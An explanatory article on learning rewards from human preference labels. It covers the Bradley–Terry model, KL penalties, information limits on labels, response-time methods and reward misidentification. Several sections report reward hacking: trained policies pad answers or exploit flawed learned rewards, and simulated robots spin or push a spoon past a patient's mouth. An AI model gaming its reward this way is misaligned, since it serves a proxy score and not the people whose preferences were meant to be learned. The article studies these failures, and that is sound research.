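# Learning rewards from limited human feedback: information bottlenecks, label allocation and behavioural constraints

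## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. People compare pairs of outputs and say which is better. A separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each output a numerical score. The system then learns to produce outputs that score well. This approach relies on behaviour being easier to judge than to produce. Someone who could never program a simulated robot to do a backflip can still tell which of two attempts looks more like one.

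*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to deep neural networks. The agents played Atari games and moved simulated robots, while contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. Such agents can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could feasibly grade. Because the agents trained on a learned reward, people had to judge less than 1% of what they did, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

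Researchers then applied the method to language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used it to continue passages of text in a given style, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to build a general assistant, InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

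### From two answers to a label

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One answer looks thorough, with five paragraphs covering doses, upset stomachs and when to see a doctor, but it wrongly says that taking both drugs for a few days does no harm. The other answer correctly says, in two sentences, that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist for an alternative.

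In a comparison, a judge sees two answers and chooses the one they think is better. This choice is the preference label. It does not record why the judge preferred that answer or how strongly, and a judge in a hurry may well choose the longer one.

These labels are expensive. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and, to save time, had them rank between four and nine answers at once; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team therefore kept all the pairs from one question in the same training step. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The summarisation dataset of Stiennon and colleagues held 64,832 comparisons, and the work took thousands of hours of labelling. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF,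 Lambert puts the price of a smaller commercial contract at about $500,000. He adds that the most useful pairs come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a team often has to collect more as its model changes.

### Fitting the reward model

To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how they are connected. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. For a question $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, it gives the chance that a judge prefers $A$ as

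$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often the stronger one wins.

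The reward model itself is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the judge chose, $y_l$ is the one the judge rejected, and the average runs over all labels. If the chosen answer already leads by 1, the loss on that pair is 0.31; if it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. Each step of training widens the chosen answer's lead, and the push is larger the more probability the model had put on the wrong outcome.

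In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show that in the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features, the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on the *differences* in features between the two answers. The longer warfarin answer is less accurate, so a label in its favour raises the weight on length and lowers the weight on accuracy. Only labels on other pairs can separate the effects of length and accuracy.

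The data can determine only the differences between scores, because adding 10 to the score of every answer leaves each predicted preference unchanged. Developers therefore fix the zero by convention; Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries. More seriously, the model assumes that all judges share one reward and that their mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between two answers' scores grows. People do not behave quite like that. To allow for mistakes even on obvious choices, Christiano and colleagues assumed a constant 10% chance that the judge answers at random.

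### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Three quantities from information theory recur in everything that follows. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. For a reward difference of 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives chances of 73% and 27%, and the entropy of the label is

$$-0.73\log_2 0.73 - 0.27\log_2 0.27 \approx 0.84 \text{ bits}.$$

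So even someone who knew both rewards exactly would find the label nearly as hard to predict as a coin toss.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose one of two answers is better by exactly 1, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The label then has 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.84 bits remain once the better answer is known. The difference, 0.16 bits, is the mutual information between the label and which answer is better. Mutual information is symmetric, so a judge's label also provides 0.16 bits of information about which answer is better.

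Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a policy $\pi$ (the model in training) and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (the same model before reward training), it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. If the reference model gives the long warfarin answer half the time and the trained policy gives it 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. Papers often use natural logarithms, which give the divergence in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

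### Training the policy

With a reward model in hand, the developers train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\tau$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the second term. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model was trained, where the scores mean something. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had already reported the trade: a policy with more room to move earned a higher reward and wrote less natural text.

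The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. When the penalty is weak (small $\tau$), a mild error in the reward model can make the policy nearly certain to give the overrated answer. For example, if the two warfarin answers are equally likely under the reference model and the reward model wrongly scores the long one higher by 1, the policy gives the long answer 73% of the time with $\tau = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\tau = 0.25$.

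Best-of-$n$ sampling is a cruder way to optimise that needs no further training. It draws $n$ answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers conventionally calculate its divergence from the reference model as $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is about 6 nats when $n$ is 1,000. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, fit the policy directly to the labels without a separate reward model, but they keep the Bradley–Terry assumption and the reference model.

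### Reward hacking and the gold reward model

As KL divergence increases, the learned reward keeps rising, while the quality that people wanted rises at first, then levels off and falls. Reward hacking, or reward overoptimization, is the stage at which the learned reward still rises but that quality stagnates or gets worse. An assistant trained on comparisons like the warfarin example might first learn to address the question properly, which raises both, and later learn to pad its answers with confident paragraphs.

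Stiennon and colleagues saw this with human judges. They trained policies under weaker and weaker KL penalties against an early version of their reward model and had labellers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. They also found a bias towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

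Drawing the whole curve with human judges would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round this by replacing the people with a gold reward model, a large model whose scores count as the truth. Theirs had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller "proxy" reward models trained on those labels, and the researchers then optimised against a proxy and read off the gold score at each point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-$n$ followed

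$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

a curve that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. Larger proxies and more labels gave a higher gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times changed nothing, whereas four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that, in a simplified setting where the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, the gain over the reference model can grow no faster than $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. The comparisons give no information about answers that no judge has seen, so the policy can at best pick the best of the answers in the data, of which there are at most $2M$. The best of $2M$ draws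 from a bell curve improves very slowly as $M$ grows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The result also suggests letting the policy move further from the reference model only in step with $\log M$, since any extra freedom mostly leads to reward hacking.

Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and the results fit this form well ($R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99). A plain logarithm fits about equally well for their smallest proxy, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. They selected and reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

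The gold method is limited because a gold reward model doesn't make the errors that human labellers make when they are tired or lack medical knowledge, and its own errors count as correct. If the gold model and the proxy share a bias towards long answers, the experiment cannot reveal it.

### Where people still make the comparisons

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge scores one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the reward then depends heavily on how good the judge is. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of feedback where no automatic check exists.

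People are still involved in the process. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, that it engages workers who help to improve its models through "preference selection", alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, but does not separate human preferences from those of AI systems. Lambert writes that the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown. Human labels can also be used earlier, to train the AI systems that give feedback. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses pairwise preference labels to train both the AI judge and the model that writes its rubrics, so that their scores reproduce the order people chose.

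### Four places where information narrows or changes

Between what people want and what the policy ends up doing, there are four points at which someone can restrict or reshape the information.

Information can first be lost when the judge assesses the answers. A judge who skims the warfarin answers, or who has never heard of the interaction, may produce a label that reflects little more than length. Later steps can't recover an accuracy judgement from that label, because the judge never made one.

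The choice of comparisons and judges determines what a reward model can learn from the labels. Comparing two equally accurate answers of different lengths provides no information about accuracy. The warfarin pair can provide that information if a pharmacist judges it, though a pharmacist's time costs more.

The labels don't determine which features the reward model should use to score an answer. Developers can narrow the options by penalising the model for retaining information about an answer that doesn't help predict the label, by blocking a cue such as length, or by making the score depend only on named concepts such as "medically accurate".

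When the policy is trained against the reward model, a constraint can limit how far it exploits errors in the model's score. The standard constraint is a KL penalty, though in experiments by Gao and colleagues it improved the gold score no more than stopping the training early did. Other constraints compare the policy's behaviour with behaviour that people have already accepted. Under such a constraint, an assistant whose answers to questions like the warfarin one kept getting longer would reach a limit even while its score was still rising.

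## How much a preference label reveals about what people want

A preference label has two possible values, so it can carry at most 1 bit of information. It usually carries far less about what people want, because the choice also depends on chance, habit and how closely the judge looked. Suppose a hundred hurried judges compare the two warfarin answers and split almost evenly. Each label is then hard to predict and has close to 1 bit of entropy, but a coin toss has as much entropy and contains no information about the answers.

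When judges split evenly between two answers, they may have missed a large difference. The Bradley–Terry model can fit an even split only by assigning the two answers nearly equal rewards.

### A judge who pays for information

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, treats looking closely as a cost. The idea comes from rational inattention, a theory in economics in which people decide how much to find out before they choose. The judge starts out not knowing what the two answers contain, and picks the way of choosing that maximises

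$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}] - \kappa\, I(\text{evidence};\text{choice}),$$

where the payoff is higher for choosing the better answer, $I$ is the mutual information between the evidence and the choice, and $\kappa$ is the price of each unit of information. Checking every sentence against a drug reference ties the choice closely to the evidence, at a high price. Tossing a coin costs nothing.

In the solution, the log odds of choosing one option over the other are the judge's general leaning towards that option plus $1/\kappa$ times the difference in payoff. Xing turns this into a model of any comparison:

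$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose 1})}{P(\text{choose 0})} = \eta + \beta\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward, which the judge would see after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier $\beta$ scales $\Delta$, and the default $\eta$ covers leanings unrelated to $\Delta$, such as a habit of picking the first answer or the longer one.

If the short, accurate warfarin answer is better by 4, a pharmacist with a multiplier of 1 and no default chooses it 98% of the time. A hurried judge with a multiplier of 0.025 has log odds of only 0.1 and chooses it 52.5% of the time. If that judge also has a default of 0.5 in favour of long answers, the log odds fall to −0.4 and the share falls to 40%. Collecting more labels from such judges would make the estimate of that share more precise, but most of the labels would still favour the worse answer.

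Xing says that rational inattention motivates the model but that he doesn't derive it from the theory. The economic result describes a judge's choice given one particular state of the evidence, and it does not by itself give the chance of each label averaged over all the states the judge might have faced. The result also fails when the judge already knows which answer is better, since that judge would choose it every time. The formula is exact only when the judge doesn't know the true difference in advance and still has some chance of choosing either option. Otherwise it is a convenient description, in which $\beta$ reflects skill and eyesight as well as effort. Everything Xing proves below is about the formula, and whether judges follow it has to be tested with data.

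### Close answers and hidden differences

A comparison can be hard because the answers are close in value or because a large difference between them is difficult to notice. Two equally accurate answers that differ slightly in wording might have a true difference in value of 0.1, and a fully attentive judge would choose the better one 52.5% of the time. The hurried judge in the warfarin example, with no default, produces the same split from a true difference of 4. A Bradley–Terry fit gives both pairs a gap of 0.1, which is correct for the reworded pair but makes the reward model score the dangerous warfarin answer almost as high as the safe one.

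Xing argues that hidden differences matter most for alignment, because a capable system's worst outputs may be fluent but subtly misleading, or helpful now and harmful later. That seems right, but the argument is about where errors do damage. He does not measure how common hidden differences are in real preference data.

The information lost through low attention is easy to calculate when the size of the difference between two answers is known but its direction is not. Suppose one answer is better by $\delta$, each is equally likely to be the better one, and there is no default. If $\beta\delta = 1$, the label carries 0.16 bits, as in the earlier example with a reward difference of 1. If $\beta\delta = 0.1$, the judge chooses the better answer only 52.5% of the time and the label carries about 0.002 bits, roughly ninety times less.

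This happens because the information falls with the square of the multiplier. Near an even split, the logistic function has a slope of 1/4, so attention moves the chance of choosing the better answer away from one half by about $\beta\delta/4$. The entropy curve is flat at its peak, and a small shift $s$ away from one half lowers the entropy by only about $2s^2$ nats. Putting the two together,

$$I \approx 2\left(\frac{\beta\delta}{4}\right)^2 = \frac{(\beta\delta)^2}{8}\ \text{nats}.$$

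A strong default reduces the information further. In Xing's general formula, the information is also proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of the label under the default alone. With a default of 3, the judge picks the favoured option about 95% of the time whatever the answers contain, and each label carries less than a fifth of the information it would without the default.

### How many labels a weak signal needs

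Xing also gives a lower bound on the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better. The KL divergence between the labels expected if one answer is better and those expected if the other is better equals $\beta\delta\tanh(\beta\delta/2)$ per label. Divergence adds up over independent labels. Any method that gets the direction wrong with probability at most $\alpha$ needs a total divergence of at least $2(1-2\alpha)^2$. Dividing that total by the divergence per label gives the lower bound. When the signal is weak, the bound is close to

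$$\left(\frac{2(1-2\alpha)}{\beta\delta}\right)^2.$$

For an error rate of 5%, the numbers come out as follows.

| Multiplier × difference | Judge chooses the better answer | Information per label | Xing's lower bound | Labels for a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.16 bits | 4 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0018 bits | 325 | about 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 0.000018 bits | about 32,400 | about 108,000 |

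A majority vote is the best possible rule in this setting, so the bound is too low by a factor of about three, but it scales correctly. Each time the product falls by a factor of ten, the number of labels needed rises about a hundredfold. When the signal is weak, doubling a judge's attention helps as much as collecting four times as many labels. If the multiplier is zero, no number of labels helps.

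The same accounting works when there are many possible rewards to tell apart. Xing applies Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how often anyone can identify the right one of $M$ equally likely possibilities from a given amount of information. If label $t$ can distinguish any two of the candidate rewards by at most $d_t$ nats of KL divergence, the chance of picking the wrong reward is at least

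$$1 - \frac{\sum_t d_t + \log 2}{\log M}.$$

With 1,000 candidates and an error rate of 10%, the labels must supply at least 5.5 nats of information. If the candidates predict log odds of at most 1 in either direction, developers need at least 12 labels. If the log odds are at most 0.1, they need at least about 1,100. The bound holds even when developers choose each comparison based on earlier answers, so active selection cannot make up for judges' inattention.

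### What the labels leave undetermined

All these calculations assume the multiplier and the default are known, but in practice developers see only the choices. Suppose 52.5% of judges prefer the short warfarin answer, which makes the log odds 0.1. A true difference of 0.1 with a multiplier of 1 would produce that result, and so would a difference of 4 with a multiplier of 0.025. The long answer could even be better by 1, if judges paid full attention but had a default of 1.1 in favour of short answers.

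Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. For any rewards and multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. Even without defaults, any rewards that rank the majority's choice higher in every compared pair will fit, given suitable multipliers. Collecting more labels of the same kind or training a larger reward model can't show which explanation is correct, because they all predict the same labels. A Bayesian prior would favour some of these explanations, but that preference would come from the prior rather than the labels.

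However, the proof lets every pair have its own multiplier and default, and developers can often rule some of this out. If they show each pair in both orders and average the log odds, a habit of choosing the first answer cancels, but a habit of choosing the longer answer does not, because that answer is longer in either position. If a pharmacist picks the short warfarin answer 98% of the time and hurried judges pick it 52.5% of the time, the pair can hardly be a near-tie. Both checks work because they add information that more votes under the same conditions would not provide.

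Even an attentive judge's label may reflect what they expect of the agent as well as what they want. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A judge who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road, while one who expects mistakes will prefer the long road, even though both want the car to arrive quickly and safely. In the paper's model, the label depends on how good each action would be if the agent then behaved as the judge expects. In a human study, priming participants about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. If people's expectations changed but their values did not, a reward model trained on their labels would still learn different rewards.

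### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Unequal attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most judges are right about every pair. Suppose three answers to the warfarin question have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Answer A warns about bleeding and suggests a safer painkiller, B only gives the warning, and C is the long answer that gets the interaction wrong. A pharmacist compares B with C, while hurried judges handle the other two pairs. Xing works through such a case with multipliers of $\varepsilon$ for A against B, $\varepsilon/2$ for A against C and $5\varepsilon$ for B against C. The log odds in favour of the better answer are then

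$$\ell_{AB} = \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_{AC} = \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_{BC} = 5\varepsilon.$$

All three are positive, so every majority is correct. But the Bradley–Terry model needs log odds that add up. A's advantage over C should equal its advantage over B plus B's advantage over C, which makes $6\varepsilon$, and the judges' choices give $\varepsilon$. No three scores can fit that. When log odds are small, the fit comes close to least squares. If each pair gets the same number of labels and C's score is fixed at 0, the scores $a$ and $b$ minimise

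$$(a-b-\varepsilon)^2 + (a-\varepsilon)^2 + (b-5\varepsilon)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2a - b = 2\varepsilon$ and $2b - a = 4\varepsilon$, so $a = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and $b = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$, the same values as in Xing's example. B scores higher than A because the pharmacist's lopsided verdict against C raises B's score, while A has only two narrow wins.

The result also holds when $\varepsilon$ is not tiny. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, judges choose the better answer 60%, 60% and 88% of the time, and solving the logistic fit exactly gives scores of 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, so B still ranks above A. The ranking also depends on how often each pair is labelled. In the least-squares version, A returns to the top if the B–C pair gets fewer than a third as many labels as each of the others. Buying more of the pharmacist's labels on that pair can therefore make the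 ranking worse. If all three pairs had received equally poor attention, the scores would have shrunk by a common factor, and enough labels would have given the right order.

A reward can also be wrong when judges' log odds add up perfectly. If judges default to a familiar format, and this works like a fixed bonus for each answer, the log odds can still add up, but the fitted reward will include the bonus. The next section covers how trained reward models absorb such spurious features.

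The proof concerns a fixed set of answers to one question, with many votes on each pair. Preference datasets for training usually have only a few labels per pair, and most answers appear in few comparisons. In such datasets, the same conflict would have to arise through features that different answers share, which Xing leaves to future work.

### Looking for the pattern in real votes

If attention varies between pairs, real votes should contain cycles that no single score per item can explain. Xing looked for them in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models and vote for the better one. The public dataset has 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. He dropped the 31% that were ties, kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and took the largest connected group. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

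He then fitted one score to each model, which left 4.2% of the variation in log odds unexplained. Some of that must be sampling noise, so he simulated 2,000 datasets in which a single score per model generated the votes. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in these and exceeded 3.5% in one in twenty. The p-value for the real data was 0.008. The excess remained when he changed the minimum number of votes to 50 or 200. When he counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to $p = 0.06$, and when he also included pairs with few votes, the excess was not significant.

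The misfit is small. The best single score loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, of which perhaps 0.0013 remain after a rough correction for noise. The misfit is also weak evidence for inattention. Xing notes that the votes pool many people and many prompts, and pooling alone can create cycles. One model might beat another on coding questions and lose to it on poetry, with a different mix of questions for each pair. The study gives good reason to doubt that one score per model explains the votes, but it doesn't identify the cause or show that any model was misranked.

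### Response time and gaze

Measuring attention more directly requires a task where the true difference is known. Xing reanalysed an experiment that Tavares, Perona and Rangel published in 2017, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap, in steps from −3 to 3. They also recorded how long each choice took and where the person looked.

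The slope linking the gap to the log odds ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive participant to 2.70 for the most sensitive. At a gap of one step, these slopes correspond to choosing correctly 61% and 94% of the time. For small gaps, this sixfold difference in slope means a 36-fold difference in information per label.

A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, while response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. At the same gap, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 rise in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step in the true gap. This does not show that looking causes the choice, because people may look longer at a bar they are already leaning towards.

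The usual account of why quick choices indicate large differences is the drift-diffusion model. The judge accumulates noisy evidence at an average rate $r$ and chooses when the total reaches a threshold $a$ in favour of one option or the other. In Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, $r$ is the difference in reward, and

$$P(\text{choose the better}) = \sigma(2ar), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{decision time}] = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}.$$

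The choices alone follow a Bradley–Terry model. Response times help most when preferences are strong. With $a = 1$, raising $r$ from 3 to 5 moves the chance of choosing the better option from 99.8% to 99.995%, which would take thousands of labels to notice. The same change cuts the average decision time by 40%. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error from fitting choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, but grows only polynomially when the fit also uses response times. Their method did better than fitting choices alone in simulations and on an image-preference task. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also reports that response times help when preferences are strong. Under the same kind of model, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model learning from examples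 in its prompt cannot always adapt to a new person's reward from choices alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

It is less clear that response time can expose a hidden difference. Xing suggests that it can separate a near-tie from a large gap that judges failed to resolve. The drift-diffusion formulas support this when the failure comes from haste. A careful judge with $a = 1$ and $r = 0.1$ picks the better answer 55% of the time. So does a hasty judge with $a = 0.1$ and $r = 1$, but in about a hundredth of the time, so choices and times together can tell the two apart. But if a careful judge reads both warfarin answers without knowing about the interaction, evidence for the accurate answer accumulates slowly, however large the true difference is, and the judge's times look just like those for a near-tie. The experiment with the bars didn't test this case, because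 participants could see everything they needed.

Results from real language-model annotation are discouraging so far. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by apparent preference strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps in score. It ranks response times only within one annotator's work, because some people are faster than others. With simulated response times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with 61–83% as much data. On MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, real response times didn't help. The annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which may have obscured any link between response time and preference strength.

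Agreement between annotators worked better. MultiPref has four judgements of each pair, and ranking pairs by their level of agreement raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. It also matched the ordinary fit's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Each pair still needs four judgements, so the saving applies to teams that already collect several labels per comparison. Using the annotators' own ratings of whether a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

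### The capacity of human feedback

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) argues more broadly, on purely theoretical grounds, that human feedback has a fixed capacity and that beyond a certain point more data cannot reduce a system's errors.

It assumes that information about what people want, $U$, reaches the developers in two stages. People first form a judgement $H$, then express it as feedback $Y$. Each stage has a finite capacity, the most information it can pass on in a given context. The second stage can't recover information lost in the first, so the feedback carries no more information about $U$ than the smaller of the two capacities. $C$ is the average of this smaller capacity across contexts.

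Next, Cao imagines $M$ different things that people might want, all equally likely, each with its own best action. The right action costs at most $\varepsilon$, and mistaking one target for another costs at least $\varepsilon + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is now an extra cost. Fano's inequality then sets a floor on the average cost:

$$\text{cost} \ge (\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1 - \frac{C+\log 2}{\log M}\right).$$

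If there are 1,000 possible targets, the feedback carries 1 bit and any mistake incurs a loss of 1, the floor is 0.80. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 8 bits. The formula does not include the number of training examples, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot lower the floor.

That conclusion doesn't follow for repeated labels about the same target, because the theorem assumes the system sees only one feedback signal, $Y$, before it acts. If people gave $n$ independent signals about the same target, the available information could be as much as $nC$, and the floor would fall as $n$ rose. With 1 bit per signal and 1,000 targets, the floor would disappear after nine signals. A later lemma in Cao's paper lets information grow with the number of samples, but each sample has a new target. Xing's version of the Fano bound accounts for repeated labels by adding up the information over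 labels.

A floor does remain if the judges share the same mistake. Suppose none of them knows that warfarin interacts with ibuprofen. A thousand of their labels then carry no more information about the right answer than their shared, incomplete judgement does. So the claim depends on whether information is lost separately for each label or once for everyone. Cao's model assumes that both stages operate independently for each sample, which is the case where repetition helps most.

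Cao pairs the floor with an upper bound on the error that also depends on the capacity. The capacity term grows in proportion to the number of examples and is then divided by that number, so a capacity of 1 bit still contributes about 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1, even with unlimited data. An upper bound that high rules out very little. Cao also suggests that once a model has extracted the useful signal, further optimisation fits the quirks of the feedback, which would help to explain flattery and reward hacking. This is a plausible reading of other people's findings, but the paper does not test it.

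Nobody can yet quantify the capacity of real judges. Cao defines it as the most information that any permitted way of judging or expressing could convey, and leaves open which ways are permitted. It also depends on how much people's wishes vary, so the same judge has a different capacity for each task. Cao lists estimating it in practice as a limitation and a priority for future work. A label with two possible values cannot carry more than 1 bit, which caps the second stage for simple comparisons. For the first stage, researchers would need to know what people want independently of what they say, just as the experimenters with the tilted bars knew the angles because they had set them.

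## How a reward model can fit the labels and learn the wrong reward

A reward model can predict people's choices almost perfectly on held-out comparisons (new ones from the same source as the training data), yet a policy trained to optimise it can do badly under the true reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this reward misidentification in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. A common cause is causal confusion, where the model relies on a feature that accompanies good behaviour in the training data but isn't the reason people preferred that behaviour.

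Misidentification can happen even when every label is correct, unlike label noise or the attention-driven ranking errors in the previous section. A misidentified reward also predicts new comparisons well, unlike an overfitted model, so a held-out test doesn't reveal the problem. Reward hacking comes later, when a policy learns behaviour that the wrong reward overrates.

### Two rewards that fit the same labels

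Suppose pharmacists compare 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions and always choose the more accurate one. In 950 pairs, the more accurate answer is also longer, because careful answers tend to cover more. A reward based only on word count agrees with 95% of the labels and will do about as well on new pairs from the same source.

Let $a$ and $\ell$ be the differences in accuracy and length between two answers, each either +1 or −1, and let the difference in reward be $w_a a + w_\ell \ell$. In the 950 ordinary pairs, $a$ and $\ell$ are equal, so the reward difference depends only on the sum of the weights. Weights $(w_a, w_\ell)$ of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) therefore all give the chosen answer an 88% chance of being preferred. In the warfarin pair, the accurate answer is the short one, and the same weights give reward differences of 2, 0 and −2 between the accurate answer and the other.

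Only the other 50 pairs can distinguish between these rewards. A regression given accuracy and length as inputs would learn from those pairs that accuracy matters. A real reward model has to infer accuracy from the text, which requires medical knowledge, while length is easy to detect.

Training a policy on the learned reward makes the problem worse, because the policy can keep lengthening an answer that is already fully accurate. If the judges compared answers of 50 to 400 words, the policy may end up writing answers of 2,000 words, a length for which there are no labels.

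### High accuracy and bad behaviour in simulated robots

Tien and colleagues studied simulated tasks in which they knew the true reward. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers mixed random actions into an expert policy at different rates to produce behaviour ranging from excellent to useless. They used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs without error and fitted a reward model to the labels. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for the policy trained on the true reward.

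| Task | Held-out accuracy | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The Reacher arm folds up and spins. The feeding robot moves the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In all three tasks, the learned reward scores the bad policy above the good one, so the policies failed because the learned reward was wrong, not because they were poorly trained.

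In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a reward for reducing the *signed* distance to the mouth fitted about as well as a reward for reducing the distance itself. But the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. In Reacher, joint speed was slightly correlated with the true reward, so the model learned a small positive weight on speed. Spinning very fast therefore produced a large score, even though the weight was small.

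More labels helped in some tasks much more than in others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher, and the rate stayed near zero in Itch Scratching. In a fourth task, in which a simulated cheetah runs, the larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward depending essentially on forward speed alone.

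They then varied the conditions one at a time. Removing distractor features, such as joint angles and speeds, drastically improved results in Reacher but didn't help in Feeding, where the error involved a feature that mattered.

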